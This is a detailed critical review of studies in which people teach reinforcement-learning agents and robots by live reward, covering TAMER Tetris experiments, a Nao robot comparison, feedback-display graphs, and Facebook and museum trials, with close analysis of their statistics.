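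In the other two groups, the researchers dropped each failed student along with that student's partner, which left 10 of the 30 pairs. If partners' successes were unrelated, 8 to 13 pairs would be expected to remain, depending on how the nine agents that scored between the successes and the failures are counted. The result therefore gives no sign that a bad schedule of misbehavior made both agents that followed it fail. How each student trained the agent probably mattered more.

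### More feedback without better agents

The 36 students who remained, 16 in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others, generally gave feedback more often than the full sample, so people who trained good agents gave more feedback, on average, than people who did not. The reactive group now gave the most, followed by the yoked group. The researchers call the difference between the reactive and greedy groups marginal (p < 0.1). A second test, which does not assume a bell curve, put the upper confidence bound of the greedy group at 0.83 and the lower bound of the reactive group at 0.82. Successful students in the reactive group thus responded to more than four in five placements.

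Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehavior draws feedback, and they claim to be the first to establish a causal link between misbehavior and a teacher's attention. Earlier classroom research had found that children who misbehave more get more attention, but it could not show which caused which. Random assignment normally settles that question, but here the effect appears only after the researchers dropped everyone who failed, and misbehavior itself seems to have made failure more common. Students had to be more diligent to succeed with a misbehaving agent than with a greedy one, so the successful students in the reactive group may have been people who would have given any agent a lot of feedback. The yoked group weakens this objection, because its students also faced misbehavior but gave less feedback. However, each group had only ten people, so that comparison is weak evidence.

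Reinforcement learning usually divides an agent's actions into exploitation, taking the action it currently predicts is best, and exploration, trying another to find out whether it is better. The researchers point out that a misbehaving agent takes worse actions for a third reason, to change how a person behaves. That is a fair addition to the theory, even though this version of the idea did not work.

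The extra feedback did not produce better agents. Among the successful students, performance no longer differed significantly between groups, though the researchers warn that selecting people on performance biases this comparison. They offer two explanations. Examples from bad moves may teach the agent to distinguish mediocre placements from terrible ones, when it needs to distinguish the best placement from the second best. In a model that is a weighted sum of features, fitting the bad moves more closely may even make predictions for the good moves less accurate. Alternatively, students may have become frustrated with an agent that kept making poor moves and judged it less carefully.

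Both explanations are conjecture. The researchers describe a test that could separate them, but the paper does not report its result. They could keep every placement from the experiment, replace the students' feedback with feedback from one fixed rule, and retrain the agents. If the agents from the misbehaving groups still did worse, that would suggest the placements were the cause, and if the gap disappeared, that would suggest the students' feedback was. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem, in which displaying the agent's uncertainty on screen increased feedback but did not improve performance.

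In Tetris, feedback frequency is correlated with success but does not seem to cause much of it, at least at the levels these students reached. A student who responds to almost nothing will fail, but one who already responds to most placements gains little from responding to a few more. Success could also lead students to give more feedback, since a student whose agent is improving has a reason to keep pressing keys, while one whose agent keeps losing may not.

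### Why an agent might never get going

The paper shows that the split exists and does not explain it. Three explanations seem plausible, and all of them are conjecture.

Early mislabelling is one possible reason that most agents either succeeded or failed outright. Wrong feedback carries over to similar placements, and Knox and Stone expect TAMER to work best with a reward model that generalises broadly. Suppose an agent starts with all its weights at zero and lays its first long piece flat, and the student presses the reward key once. The tallest column has risen by one row, so with a step size of 0.01 the weight on height becomes +0.01, and the agent now predicts more reward for placements that build upwards. It stands the next long piece on end, which raises the tallest column by four rows. If the student punishes this once, the weight falls to about −0.03 and the agent no longer prefers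 height. If the student gives no feedback, the agent goes on preferring height until someone corrects it.

In this example, a single early error does lasting damage only if the student fails to punish what follows from it. The results for the 36 successful students also suggest that agents can recover from a bad start. Only 58.3% of their agents (21 of 36) cleared more than 10 lines after 80 placements, and only 72.2% (26 of 36) did after 160. By 240 placements the share had passed 90%, and it stayed there. So at least ten students had a poor agent after 160 placements and still ended up with a good one. Telling whether the failed students made more mistakes at the start or made the same mistake throughout would require analyzing their individual key presses.

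Greedy play is another possible cause of the failures, because a greedy agent could get stuck in a bad style of play and never reach the boards where it would learn something better. Programs that learn Tetris from the score have this problem. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) describes an older method called LSPI that is completely greedy and struggles to learn Tetris unless it starts from a policy that already clears some lines. Two of the paper's own methods, which explore, learned from scratch and reached about 3,500 and 4,500 lines.

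LSPI gets no reward until it clears a line, while a TAMER agent's trainer can respond to the first piece. The 2012 experiment also counts against this explanation, because agents that sometimes took non-greedy actions did worse than the greedy ones. The test was not clean, however, because misbehavior sent agents to the worst available placement as well as the second best. More careful exploration might have helped some of the 23.

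The remaining explanation is that success in Tetris leads to more success, because a better agent plays longer games. An agent has to place at least 250 pieces to clear 100 lines, since each row takes ten blocks and each piece has four. An agent that clears no lines can place at most 50 pieces before the board is full. Over 800 placements, a student with a failing agent therefore watches at least 16 games, while one with a successful agent may watch three or fewer.

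This changes which placements the students judge, though both still judge 800. The first student mostly sees boards that are filling up with holes, where every option is poor and it is hard to tell which is least bad. The second sees tidy boards, where one placement is often plainly right. Clearer choices should lead to more accurate feedback, which should in turn lead to tidier boards. In this way, two students who start out almost equally skilled could end up with very different results.

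A later experiment with a different game fits this account, though it changed too much else to confirm it. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes teaching a neural-network version of the agent to play a bowling video game, after a 10-minute practice session and with an experimenter supervising. All nine agents matched or beat their trainer's average score. If each trainer had the 29% risk of failure seen among the Tetris students, the chance of nine successes would be less than one in twenty. A bowling game lasts ten frames however badly the agent plays, so a weak agent does not lose early and start again. But the learner was also more powerful, the trainers had more help, and matching a person who has just played two games of bowling may be easier than keeping a Tetris board clear.

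## Non-experts teaching a robot by reward and by demonstration

The Tetris students each judged about 800 placements, but a physical robot takes several seconds per action, so its trainer gets far fewer chances to respond. In the most complete comparison of live reward with other ways of teaching a robot, 31 people had ten minutes per method, and none taught the whole task by reward. This result is better evidence about the method than about differences between people.

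*A practical comparison of three robot learning from demonstration algorithms* (Toris, Suay and Chernova, 2012) reported the study briefly, and Suay (2016) described it in detail in a thesis. Of the 31 participants, 14 called themselves novices in robotics, 11 had no background in it, and 6 called themselves experts. Each taught a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to clear three crawling toy bugs from a table. The robot had three ready-made actions. It could pick up a bug in front of it with a magnet in its right hand, sweep a bug towards that spot with a brush in its left, or wait for one second. It had to learn which action suited the position of the nearest bug.

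Everyone used three methods, and the order varied between three groups:

- Live reward. The person clicked on a screen to reward or punish the robot's last action. They could also give guidance, which narrowed the robot's choice of next action without dictating it. The learning program was Interactive Reinforcement Learning, by Thomaz and Breazeal.
- Behavior Networks. The person moved the robot's arms through the task, and the program built a plan from the order of the steps.
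- Confidence-Based Autonomy. When the program was not confident enough about what to do, it prompted the person to pick the right action from a list. The person could also correct an action the robot had just chosen.

### What the robots learned

Participants could stop early, but every session ran the full ten minutes. Suay scored each robot by the share of bug positions in which it would choose the right action. The best robot taught by live reward scored about 22%. Behavior Networks produced only three scores: 0%, 10.4% and 77.1%. The robots that scored 77.1% had learned only to wait, which is the right action in 77.1% of positions. No participant taught the sweep with Behavior Networks. Robots taught with Confidence-Based Autonomy were the most accurate at picking up and sweeping, and those taught by live reward came second.

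This measure is a poor guide to how many bugs a robot would catch, since a robot that never moved would score higher on it than every robot taught by reward. After each session, the participants rated how well the robot had learned, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very well). With Behavior Networks, higher-scoring robots tended to get lower ratings, so the participants seem to have judged the robots by how many bugs they caught. The table gives the correlations between scores and ratings, which can run from −1 to 1.

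| Method | Amount of teaching and robot's score | Robot's score and trainer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Live reward | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Behavior Networks | 0.48 | −0.35 |
| Confidence-Based Autonomy | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The correlation of 0.35 means that the number of rewards and the improvement in accuracy share about 12% of their variation (0.35 squared), which does not establish that one caused the other. Suay instead takes it to mean that giving more rewards was about 35% responsible for the improvement. With 31 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.63.

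Toris and colleagues found that participants preferred controlling the robot directly, by moving it, choosing its action or guiding it, to judging what it had already done. Guidance was part of the live-reward method, so the preference was against reward and correction, not against that whole session.

### Slow actions

Picking up took the Nao about nine seconds and sweeping about five. If it chose its three actions equally often, they would average five seconds, so it could take at most 120 actions in ten minutes, even with no pause for feedback. The program learned separately about each of 100 cells in the camera image, which made 300 combinations of cell and action, and it would have tried at most 40% of them. Unlike the Tetris agents, it could not apply feedback to similar situations.

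Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had already tested how guidance affects training time on a Nao robot. The robot had to photograph magnetic objects, identify each as one of two types, and drop it in the right cup. The only trainer was Suay, a roboticist who had practised many times, so the results are a best case. The program distinguished 360 situations in the small version of the task and 6,480 in the large version, where it described each object in more detail. Each result below is the average of three runs.

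| Version | Guidance | Actions needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 135 | 18 min |
| Small | Yes | 82 | 14 min |
| Large | No | 367 | 55 min |
| Large | Yes | 201 | 31 min |

The robot had eleven possible actions. If all eleven are available, one is right, and the trainer punishes each wrong one so that the robot doesn't repeat it, the robot needs six tries on average to find the right one. That takes about a minute at the 9.8 seconds per action that Suay reports for the large version. If the trainer clicks on the area to the robot's right, only two actions remain, and the average falls to one and a half tries. A person teaching by demonstration needs to show the right action only once.

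Differences between trainers take longer to make up when the agent acts slowly. If one Tetris trainer needs 100 more placements than another to get the same result, the extra training takes a few minutes. On this Nao, 100 more actions take over a quarter of an hour, and 800 actions, the number of placements in a Tetris session, would take more than two hours. Trainers who start slowly also fail if sessions are short. At least ten of the successful Tetris students still had poor agents after 160 placements, and a ten-minute robot session would have ended long before that point.

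### What the trainer can't see

A Tetris trainer and agent work from the same board, but the Nao robot's camera missed small parts of the table on the left and right, and the researchers did not tell participants exactly how much it covered. When several bugs were on the table, the program considered only the one nearest the pick-up point, so a trainer watching a different bug could punish a choice that was correct for the nearest one. All 31 participants wrote comments, and they most often asked for more information about what the robot was sensing, a better idea of what it had understood, and a more natural way to communicate with it, especially speech.

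Suay didn't measure fatigue, but many participants saw no improvement until the end of the session. Some stopped giving rewards, and others changed how they gave them, hoping for a better response. Both reactions could have made things worse. In the 2011 version of the program, silence counts as a reward of zero and still changes the robot's predictions, whereas TAMER ignores it. Every action starts with a value of 0.5. With the published settings, if the robot then moves on to another unfamiliar situation, a first full reward raises that value to 0.76, full punishment lowers it to 0.16, and silence lowers it to 0.46. If the bug-catching program worked the same way, a trainer who stayed silent because the move was fine made the robot slightly more likely to try something else next time.

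### People or method?

Suay and the other researchers could teach the robot to catch bugs with all three methods in ten minutes. General skill in robotics does not seem to explain the participants' poor results, since the six who called themselves robotics experts did no better than 22% with live reward either. The researchers had detailed knowledge of these particular programs, which the participants lacked. The researchers may have placed bugs by hand where the robot needed practice, as an expert did with Behavior Networks, though participants could move the bugs too. The thesis gives no scores for the robots that the researchers taught, so it is unclear how much better they did than the participants.

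From watching the sessions, the researchers judged that participants generally rewarded correct actions, punished incorrect ones and used guidance as intended, though the researchers did not check individual clicks against the correct actions. If their judgement is right, most of the problem was that the program needed more feedback than anyone could give in ten minutes.

Nearly everyone did badly, with scores between 0% and 22%, which makes it hard to tell good trainers from the rest and tends to weaken any correlation between scores and what trainers did. Because the same 31 people used all three methods, the researchers could have checked whether those who did well with one method also did well with the others, as with repeat runs in Mountain Car. The thesis reports correlations only within each method.

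*Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether people or the learning program caused a difference in results. The researchers asked 30 people with little experience of robots to teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. An experimenter first moved the robot's arm through an attempt that missed, and the program then tried variations on it. In half the conditions, people rated each movement from one to five stars. In the other half, they saw two movements and chose the better one. They gave this feedback on a tablet after each complete movement, so it is not quite live reward.

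The robot learned faster from choices between pairs of movements than from ratings. The two versions also used different learning programs, so Hindemith and colleagues ran both again, replacing the person with a camera that measured the distance from the ball to the cup. They concluded that the gap came from how well people gave each kind of feedback, not from the learning programs. People's rating scales differ, early movements influence later ratings, and standards drift during a session. Choosing the better of two movements avoids much of this.

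This comparison is between two kinds of feedback, so it doesn't measure how much individuals differ within either group. The only hint of such differences comes from an earlier cup-and-ball study by Vollmer and Hemion, in which some users failed to teach the robot. Hindemith and colleagues attribute those failures to teaching strategies that did not suit the learning program. If they are right, the same people might have succeeded with a different program.

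Participants did not notice the advantage, and those who chose between pairs rated the experience no better than those who gave stars. Tarakli and Di Nuovo's *User perception of Teachable Robots*, a separate study with 138 participants, also found that people considered evaluating behavior and stating preferences equally user-friendly. Reported ease of use is therefore a poor sign of which method will teach a robot more.

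### Judging a task and doing it

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) cites the bowling agents that outscored their trainers as evidence that people who teach by live reward need only judge a task, not perform it well. The 2011 pilot with sixteen students, run entirely on a screen in Mountain Car and Cart Pole, supports a more cautious view. Demonstration beat live reward in both tasks, during teaching and in offline tests. Knox and colleagues had expected that, because a demonstrator shows the right action while a reward trainer can only judge the action the agent took. They had also expected judging to require less expertise than doing, but after the pilot they suspected that people who know little about a task learn a good strategy more easily by controlling the agent. They advised that trainers be able to do a new task,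 or see it done well, before teaching it by reward.

The two positions are compatible if people already know what good performance looks like. Anyone can see that a bowling ball missed the pins, but a trainer who has never driven the car in Mountain Car may punish it for backing away from the goal, even though backing away is often the right move.

The pilot also found an advantage for reward. In Mountain Car, agents taught by demonstration drove much worse than the students who had taught them, so those students had watched good driving and could easily overestimate what the agent had learned. Agents taught by reward scored about the same in tests as during teaching, since the trainer had been watching the agent's own play all along. The Nao participants had that advantage too, but their ratings had almost no relation to the robots' scores, because so many robots did badly that there was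 little difference to rate.

### Robot studies since 2024

A brief search found no study from 2024 to 2026 that had at least ten lay people give a physical robot live reward and reported how widely their results varied. The evidence on robots is sparse and old. The closest study in subject is *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), which considers how a robot's appearance relates to trainers' bias towards positive feedback in TAMER.

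Researchers have instead asked lay people for other kinds of input. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), 40 passers-by unfamiliar with robots watched a replay of a robot arm adding toppings to ice cream. The replay stopped ten times, and each time they rated the arm and estimated how much progress it had made. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues had care providers teach by demonstration over several visits, without live feedback from a robotics expert. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares three ways to demonstrate a task, using data from eight people.

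Two recent experiments had enough participants, but what each person taught did not affect what the robot learned. The 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) believed that a robot arm was learning from their corrections as they made them, but it was following a preset path. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 non-experts corrected a robot that did use machine learning, but the researchers updated it with an expert's data, partly because updating it during a two-hour session would have taken too long. Every participant therefore worked with the same updated robot, however well they had corrected it.

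## Showing trainers how their agent is doing: 51 people on the internet

The Nao robot's trainers had wanted to know more about what it sensed and understood. Li and colleagues gave Tetris trainers information of this kind in a graph above the board, which showed either how unfamiliar the current position was to the agent or how many lines the agent had cleared. With either graph, people trained longer and pressed the keys more. The researchers also write that the unfamiliarity graph made the agents worse and the graph of cleared lines made them better, but neither difference in scores was statistically significant.

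### Training at home

The researchers recruited 70 people, aged 19 to 63, from more than ten countries by email, flyers, posters and a Facebook page. Some had a background in AI, and at least eight could not program. Everyone trained in a web browser, pressing "/" to reward and "z" to punish, and the screen flashed blue or red to confirm each press. Trainers could change how fast the pieces fell, pause the game, and come back as often as they liked for seven days.

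Apart from the graphs, the agent was the same TAMER learner that the greedy group of students taught in 2012. The students' sessions lasted about 800 placements, while the longest training at home lasted about 20,000.

Li and colleagues divided the 70 recruits evenly and at random into three groups, then dropped 19, some because they had registered but never started and others because they had come back under the wrong ID and so had trained more than one agent. That left 16 people with a plain screen, 19 with the uncertainty graph and 16 with the performance graph.

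Dropping people after random assignment can bias a comparison. Only people who came back for another session could be excluded for returning under the wrong ID, so this rule removed some of the keener trainers, and a group whose graph brought more people back would have lost more of them. The article doesn't break down the reasons for exclusion by group. From starting groups of 23 or 24, the plain and performance groups each lost seven or eight people, and the uncertainty group lost four or five.

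### What the graphs displayed

The uncertainty graph had one bar per placement. Its height came from a comparison between the current board and every earlier board on which the trainer had given feedback. The program found the three most similar of those boards and combined their distances d₁, d₂ and d₃, starting with the nearest:

U = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

Each distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two lists of 46 features, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching features. The formula needs three earlier boards, so the graph stayed empty until the trainer had given feedback three times.

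Suppose the three nearest boards are at distances of 100, 150 and 200. Then U is 55 + 45 + 30 = 130. If the trainer presses a key, the current board joins the set at distance 0, so the three nearest are at 0, 100 and 150. U falls to 0 + 30 + 22.5 = 52.5, and the trainer sees the bar shrink. It shrinks by the same amount whether the trainer rewarded or punished the move, and whether or not that judgment was right.

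The formula also leaves out the placement. Feedback on a terrible move lowers the bar for any move on a similar board, so U measures how much of the game the trainer has covered and is a poor guide to whether the agent knows what to do there. Li and colleagues chose it because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible, and they acknowledge that better measures exist.

Half of the 46 features are squares of the other half, which makes tall boards look less familiar than low ones. For two boards that differ only in the height of one column, the distance based on that height and its square is about 12 if the heights are 2 and 4, but about 44 if they are 10 and 12. An agent that plays badly builds tall stacks, so its trainer probably saw higher bars than a good agent's trainer did.

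Each bar in the performance graph showed the number of lines cleared in one game. The graph looked much like the uncertainty graph, so that the two groups would differ only in the information they got, but its vertical axis was marked in lines cleared instead of only "high" and "low". Under the exponential model used earlier, an agent that averages 300 lines clears fewer than 50 in about one game out of seven, and its trainer could easily mistake that for the agent getting worse.

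### More presses and longer sessions

The table gives each group's average as a multiple of the plain group's. The last row divides the first by the second.

| Measure | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 3.9 (p < 0.02) | 1.7 (p = 0.03) |
| Placements trained | 2.7 (p = 0.076) | 5.7 (p < 0.01) |
| Time spent training | 1.3 (p = 0.05) | 2.2 (p < 0.02) |
| Key presses per placement | 1.4 | 0.3 |

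The multiples of 3.9 and 1.7 may be too low. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues reported the same experiment and gave the differences in key presses as 390% more and 165% more, which literally means 4.9 and 2.7 times as many presses as the plain group. The 2015 article's "3.9 times more" and "1.7 times more" could mean either 3.9 and 1.7 times as many or 4.9 and 2.7 times as many.

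On both readings, the two graphs affected trainers differently. Trainers with the uncertainty graph pressed keys more often per placement than the plain group. Trainers with the performance graph pressed much less often per placement, but they let the agent make 5.7 times as many placements in 2.2 times the time, so they also seem to have sped the game up. Wanting to see a taller bar at the end of the game would be a reason to do that.

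In all three groups, trainers gave most of their feedback early on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general finding about TAMER, with people giving a lot of feedback at first and very little later. The uncertainty graph slowed the decline considerably. After 6,000 placements, only people in that group were still giving more feedback.

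The article gives averages but no table of individual trainers, though its statistical tests give a clue to how much people within each group differed. Li and colleagues first checked whether two groups had equal variances, and used a different form of the t test if they did not. For key presses, the ordinary form would have 30 degrees of freedom for the performance graph, which compares two groups of 16, and 33 for the uncertainty graph, but they report 17 and 19. They must therefore have found that the groups' variances differed significantly. The graphs most likely widened the differences in how much people trained, because a few people became absorbed in the task while others reacted much as the plain group did.

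### Scores of 645, 927 and 1,242 lines

After training, the researchers tested each final policy on 20 games. The agents in the plain group cleared 926.5 lines a game on average, those in the performance group 1,241.8, and those in the uncertainty group 645.1. One-tailed tests against the plain group gave p values of 0.27 for the performance group and 0.24 for the uncertainty group.

A one-tailed test checks for a difference in one direction, which the researcher must choose beforehand. Li and colleagues predicted that both graphs would raise scores, but the uncertainty group scored lower. The p value for that result is 0.76 in the predicted direction, and the published 0.24 is for the opposite direction. A two-tailed test, which allows for either direction, would give about 0.48 for the uncertainty graph and 0.53 for the performance graph. If the graphs had no effect on scores, differences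 at least this large would occur about half the time.

We can estimate how much the trainers' results varied from the p values. The published t values can't be used for this because each equals the 5% cut-off for its degrees of freedom, so they seem to be thresholds rather than results. A gap of 315 lines with p = 0.27 and two groups of 16 implies a standard deviation of about 1,400 lines between trainers. The comparison with the uncertainty group implies about 1,200. Both standard deviations are larger than the averages of the groups they come from. Since no agent can clear fewer than zero lines, the scores must have been very lopsided, with some agents clearing several thousand lines and most falling well below the average. That fits the Tetris results from 2012, although Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 51 agents failed.

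Scores varied so much that groups of 16 to 19 people can show very little about the effect of the performance graph. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about 700 lines worse to about 1,300 lines better. Detecting a true gain of 315 lines four times out of five would take roughly 250 trainers in each group. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume a bell curve, and the scores are lopsided.

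The researchers' wording is stronger than their evidence, and it grew stronger over time. The 2013 paper concludes, in a sentence that begins "Though not significant", that the performance graph led to "substantially better agent performance". The 2015 article says in its results section that the differences are not significant, "perhaps due to insufficient samples". Its discussion repeats the claim of substantially better performance without the qualifier, and its abstract states as a finding that performance increases only when trainers see performance information. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, cited this research as showing that an agent which informs its trainer about its performance, and about its standing among other agents, "will ultimately perform better". Some of the support for that claim comes from follow-up experiments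 that showed trainers their rank among other trainers, such as the one with 85 Facebook users by Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*.

One argument Li and colleagues give for taking the gaps seriously is that, in their plot of scores over training, the performance group is consistently on top and the uncertainty group consistently at the bottom. But the points on each curve are not independent, because they come from the same agents a few hundred placements apart. When someone stopped training, the researchers also carried that agent's final score forward to all later points. If the performance group happened to include two or three very good trainers, its curve would stay on top throughout.

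### Random feedback in place of silence

The researchers wanted to explain why the group that gave the most feedback had the lowest scores. They first analyzed the boards that received feedback, using principal component analysis, which reduces many features to a few summary dimensions. One dimension mainly reflected the stack's height and number of holes, and accounted for 45% of the variation between boards. Another reflected whether the stack was higher in the middle or at the sides, and accounted for 9%.

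For the first 300 placements, all three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, people with the performance graph kept giving feedback on fairly level boards, while people with the uncertainty graph responded to a much wider range, including many stacks that rose in the middle. Not everyone in the uncertainty group did this, and those who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

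Li and colleagues suspect that the graph distracted people from the game and led them to press keys to shrink the bars. Cause and effect are hard to separate from the boards alone because, as with the students' failing agents, poor play changes which boards a trainer sees. This could also explain why, within the uncertainty group, wide-ranging feedback went with worse play.

The researchers tested the idea of distraction by simulating it. In their model, a trainer who thinks a move is good or bad gives the appropriate feedback. A trainer with no strong view presses a random key with probability ε to reduce the agent's uncertainty, and otherwise stays silent. In the recorded sessions of the 16 people with a plain screen, they added random reward or punishment to a share ε of the placements that had received no feedback. They repeated this ten times per trainer for each of six values of ε from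 0.1 to 0.5, and trained a new agent on each altered record.

Random feedback does more harm than silence, because TAMER ignores silence. Suppose the agent predicts a reward of 0.3 for a move. A random reward gives an error of +0.7 and a random punishment an error of −1.3, so if the two are equally likely, the average error is −0.3. Over many presses, the predictions drift towards zero, and the agent loses some of the distinctions it learned from the trainer's sincere feedback. Each press also adds noise to the predictions.

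As ε rose, both the average uncertainty and the final score generally fell. At ε = 0.25, with random feedback replacing a quarter of the silences, both came very close to the values for the real uncertainty group. Over time, however, ε = 0.25 matched the real group's uncertainty only for the first 400 placements. After that, the real trainers' agents had lower uncertainty than the simulated ones, and ε = 0.5 fitted better. Li and colleagues conclude that people became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving, which in this experiment happened within the first 600 placements.

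The simulation shows that random presses at this rate would be enough to cause a drop of about 280 lines. It is weak evidence that people pressed at random, because the researchers compared several values of ε and kept the one that best reproduced a score gap that may itself be due to chance. The model also treats every silence as neutral feedback, though many silences are not. Finally, the altered records could not include corrections for the damage. A real trainer who saw the agent getting worse could correct it, and so might need to press at random more than 25% of the time to do the same harm.

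The researchers had recorded every board, placement and press, so they could have tested for distraction more directly by having a strong Tetris program judge the placements and counting how often each group's feedback agreed with it. If the uncertainty group's later presses had agreed no more often than chance, that would have been good evidence of distraction. The article reports no such comparison.

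Li and colleagues connect their results to the management maxim "you get what you measure", meaning that people work on whatever number they are shown and neglect the rest. The uncertainty graph fits the maxim well, because people who saw it gave far more feedback and its bars came down. The performance graph supports the maxim only if it raised performance, and the experiment was too small to establish that.

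### Empathy and competitiveness

The researchers also asked whether personality predicts how people train. Their questionnaire had 13 items from the Empathy Quotient (a standard self-report scale), 14 items on competitiveness adapted from a questionnaire for athletes, and eight filler items to disguise its purpose. They predicted that empathetic people would respond most to the uncertainty graph and competitive people to the performance graph, and that both would train for longer and produce better agents.

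Thirty-eight people returned the questionnaire. The table gives the main correlations. The number of people in each group can be calculated from the published r and p values.

| Group | Empathy and key presses | Empathy and final score | Competitiveness and key presses | Competitiveness and final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (38) | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Plain screen (11) | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.35 |
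| Uncertainty graph (13) | 0.23 | −0.73 | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| Performance graph (14) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

Among people with the performance graph, those who scored higher on empathy pressed the keys more (r = 0.60, p = 0.024). Among those with the uncertainty graph, the more empathetic people had worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). The researchers had predicted neither result. They expected competitiveness to matter with the performance graph, and empathy to matter with the uncertainty graph but in the opposite direction.

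Li and colleagues calculated 24 correlations, covering two traits, three measures (key presses, placements with feedback and final score) and four sets of people. At a threshold of 0.05, about one of the 24 would be significant by chance even if personality had no effect. They found three, but two of these link empathy in the performance group to key presses and to placements with feedback, which are nearly the same measure, so there are really two findings. A Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, lowers it to 0.05/24, or about 0.002, and none of the 24 correlations passes. The correction is strict when tests overlap, as these do, but even the smallest p value, 0.004, is not very surprising. If there were no real effects, 24 independent tests would produce a p value that low or lower about 9% of the time.

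Small groups also inflate the correlations that reach significance. With 13 people, r must be above about 0.55 or below about −0.55 to reach p < 0.05. With so few people, one agent that clears thousands of lines can dominate a correlation. Correlating the agents' ranks instead of their scores would have reduced that risk.

In the uncertainty group, empathy was only weakly related to the number of key presses (r = 0.23, p = 0.45) and almost unrelated to the number of placements that received feedback (r = 0.07). These correlations do not support the explanation that empathetic trainers gave more careless feedback because they were trying to reassure an agent that looked unsure of itself. If empathetic trainers did worse because of the graph, they did so without giving noticeably more feedback than the others.

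None of the twelve correlations with competitiveness was significant. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that the graphs, more than people's personalities, caused the differences in feedback quality between the groups. But with 11 to 14 people per group, the tests could have missed anything short of a very strong relationship. All twelve correlations were negative, so more competitive trainers tended, if anything, to give less feedback and have worse agents, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Among all 38 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between competitiveness and final score is about −0.51 to 0.10, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong negative one.

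## Competition, age and gender: 561 museum visitors train a Mario agent

A questionnaire on competitiveness had been of little use in predicting who would train a good Tetris agent. In two further studies, the same team made the training competitive by showing people how their agents ranked against other people's. The first study had 85 participants on Facebook. The second had 561 at a science museum in Amsterdam, about seven times as many as the larger Tetris experiment of 2012.

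### Ranked against friends on Facebook

In *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2018) studied 85 people who taught a TAMER agent through a Facebook app called Intelligent Tetris. The team had published its first results in 2014. The popular computing magazine cs4fn ran a recruiting page, *Help the Facebook scientists*, that asked readers to take part and invite their friends.

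One group had a plain screen, and another had the performance graph from the home study. A third group also had a leaderboard, which compared each person's agent with those of their Facebook friends and everyone else using the app. The last group had the leaderboard and got Facebook notifications about their standing while away from the game.

In the 2014 paper, Li and colleagues report that both leaderboard groups trained for more placements than the other two groups and gave feedback on more of them. They used Mann–Whitney tests, which compare ranks and so are not swayed by a few extreme values. This suited the data, which they had to plot on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100,000 placements. People who got notifications trained for more placements on average than people with only the leaderboard, but their median was lower. The notifications may have brought a few people back for very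 long sessions without leading the typical trainer to do more.

The leaderboard groups also had better agents on average, but the 2014 paper includes no significance test of that difference. Scores in the home study seem to have had a standard deviation of about 1,300 lines. If scores in the museum varied that much, even a comparison of the two leaderboard groups with the other two would need a gap of about 800 lines to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the paper's plot of average scores stops at 800. With half that variation, the gap would still have to be about 400 lines.

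The team's papers also disagree about the effect of the notifications. In *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) concluded that notifications got more people to train longer but did not improve the agents. They suggested that some trainers were teaching a more complex style of play, suited to a different way of scoring the game. Many versions of Tetris, for example, give extra points for clearing several rows at once, and an agent that waits to do this may clear fewer rows overall. In the 2018 article, about the same 85 people, the team claims that notifications did improve learning. The abstract on the website of Oxford's computer science department still has a draft remark after this claim, "though the effect is minor", following a percent sign, which the typesetting program LaTeX uses to hide text.

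The researchers estimated how often people looked at the leaderboard by counting how often the mouse pointer passed over its tabs. More than half of the people in the two leaderboard groups did so at least once. The count was strongly correlated with the agent's final score (r = 0.72 in the leaderboard-only group and 0.67 in the group with notifications) and with the number of placements trained (0.60 and 0.89). Competitive people may check their rank and therefore train harder, but people who keep the app open longer will also cross the tabs more often, and those whose agents are near the top have more reason to look. The number of notifications a person received was only weakly correlated with how long they trained (r = 0.18, p = 0.39).

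### Families at the museum

*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports the first results from the NEMO science museum, where 352 children and 209 adults trained an agent to play Infinite Mario. They were 6 to 72 years old and came from more than 27 countries; 340 were male and 221 female.

Visitors came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. Everyone in a group trained their own agent in the same room at the same time, for up to 15 minutes, facing away from the others. Nobody practised first, because the researchers feared that people would tire of making faces at the camera, so the study tested people in their first minutes as trainers.

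The experiment crossed two factors. Some visitors saw a leaderboard with the first names, scores and ranks of their own group. The researchers told some visitors that the agent would learn from their facial expressions as well as their key presses, and instructed them to look happy when they rewarded it and sad when they punished it. The agent actually learned only from the key presses. The table covers the 498 visitors whose data the researchers kept.

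| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 135 |
| Keys and facial expressions | 100 | 154 |

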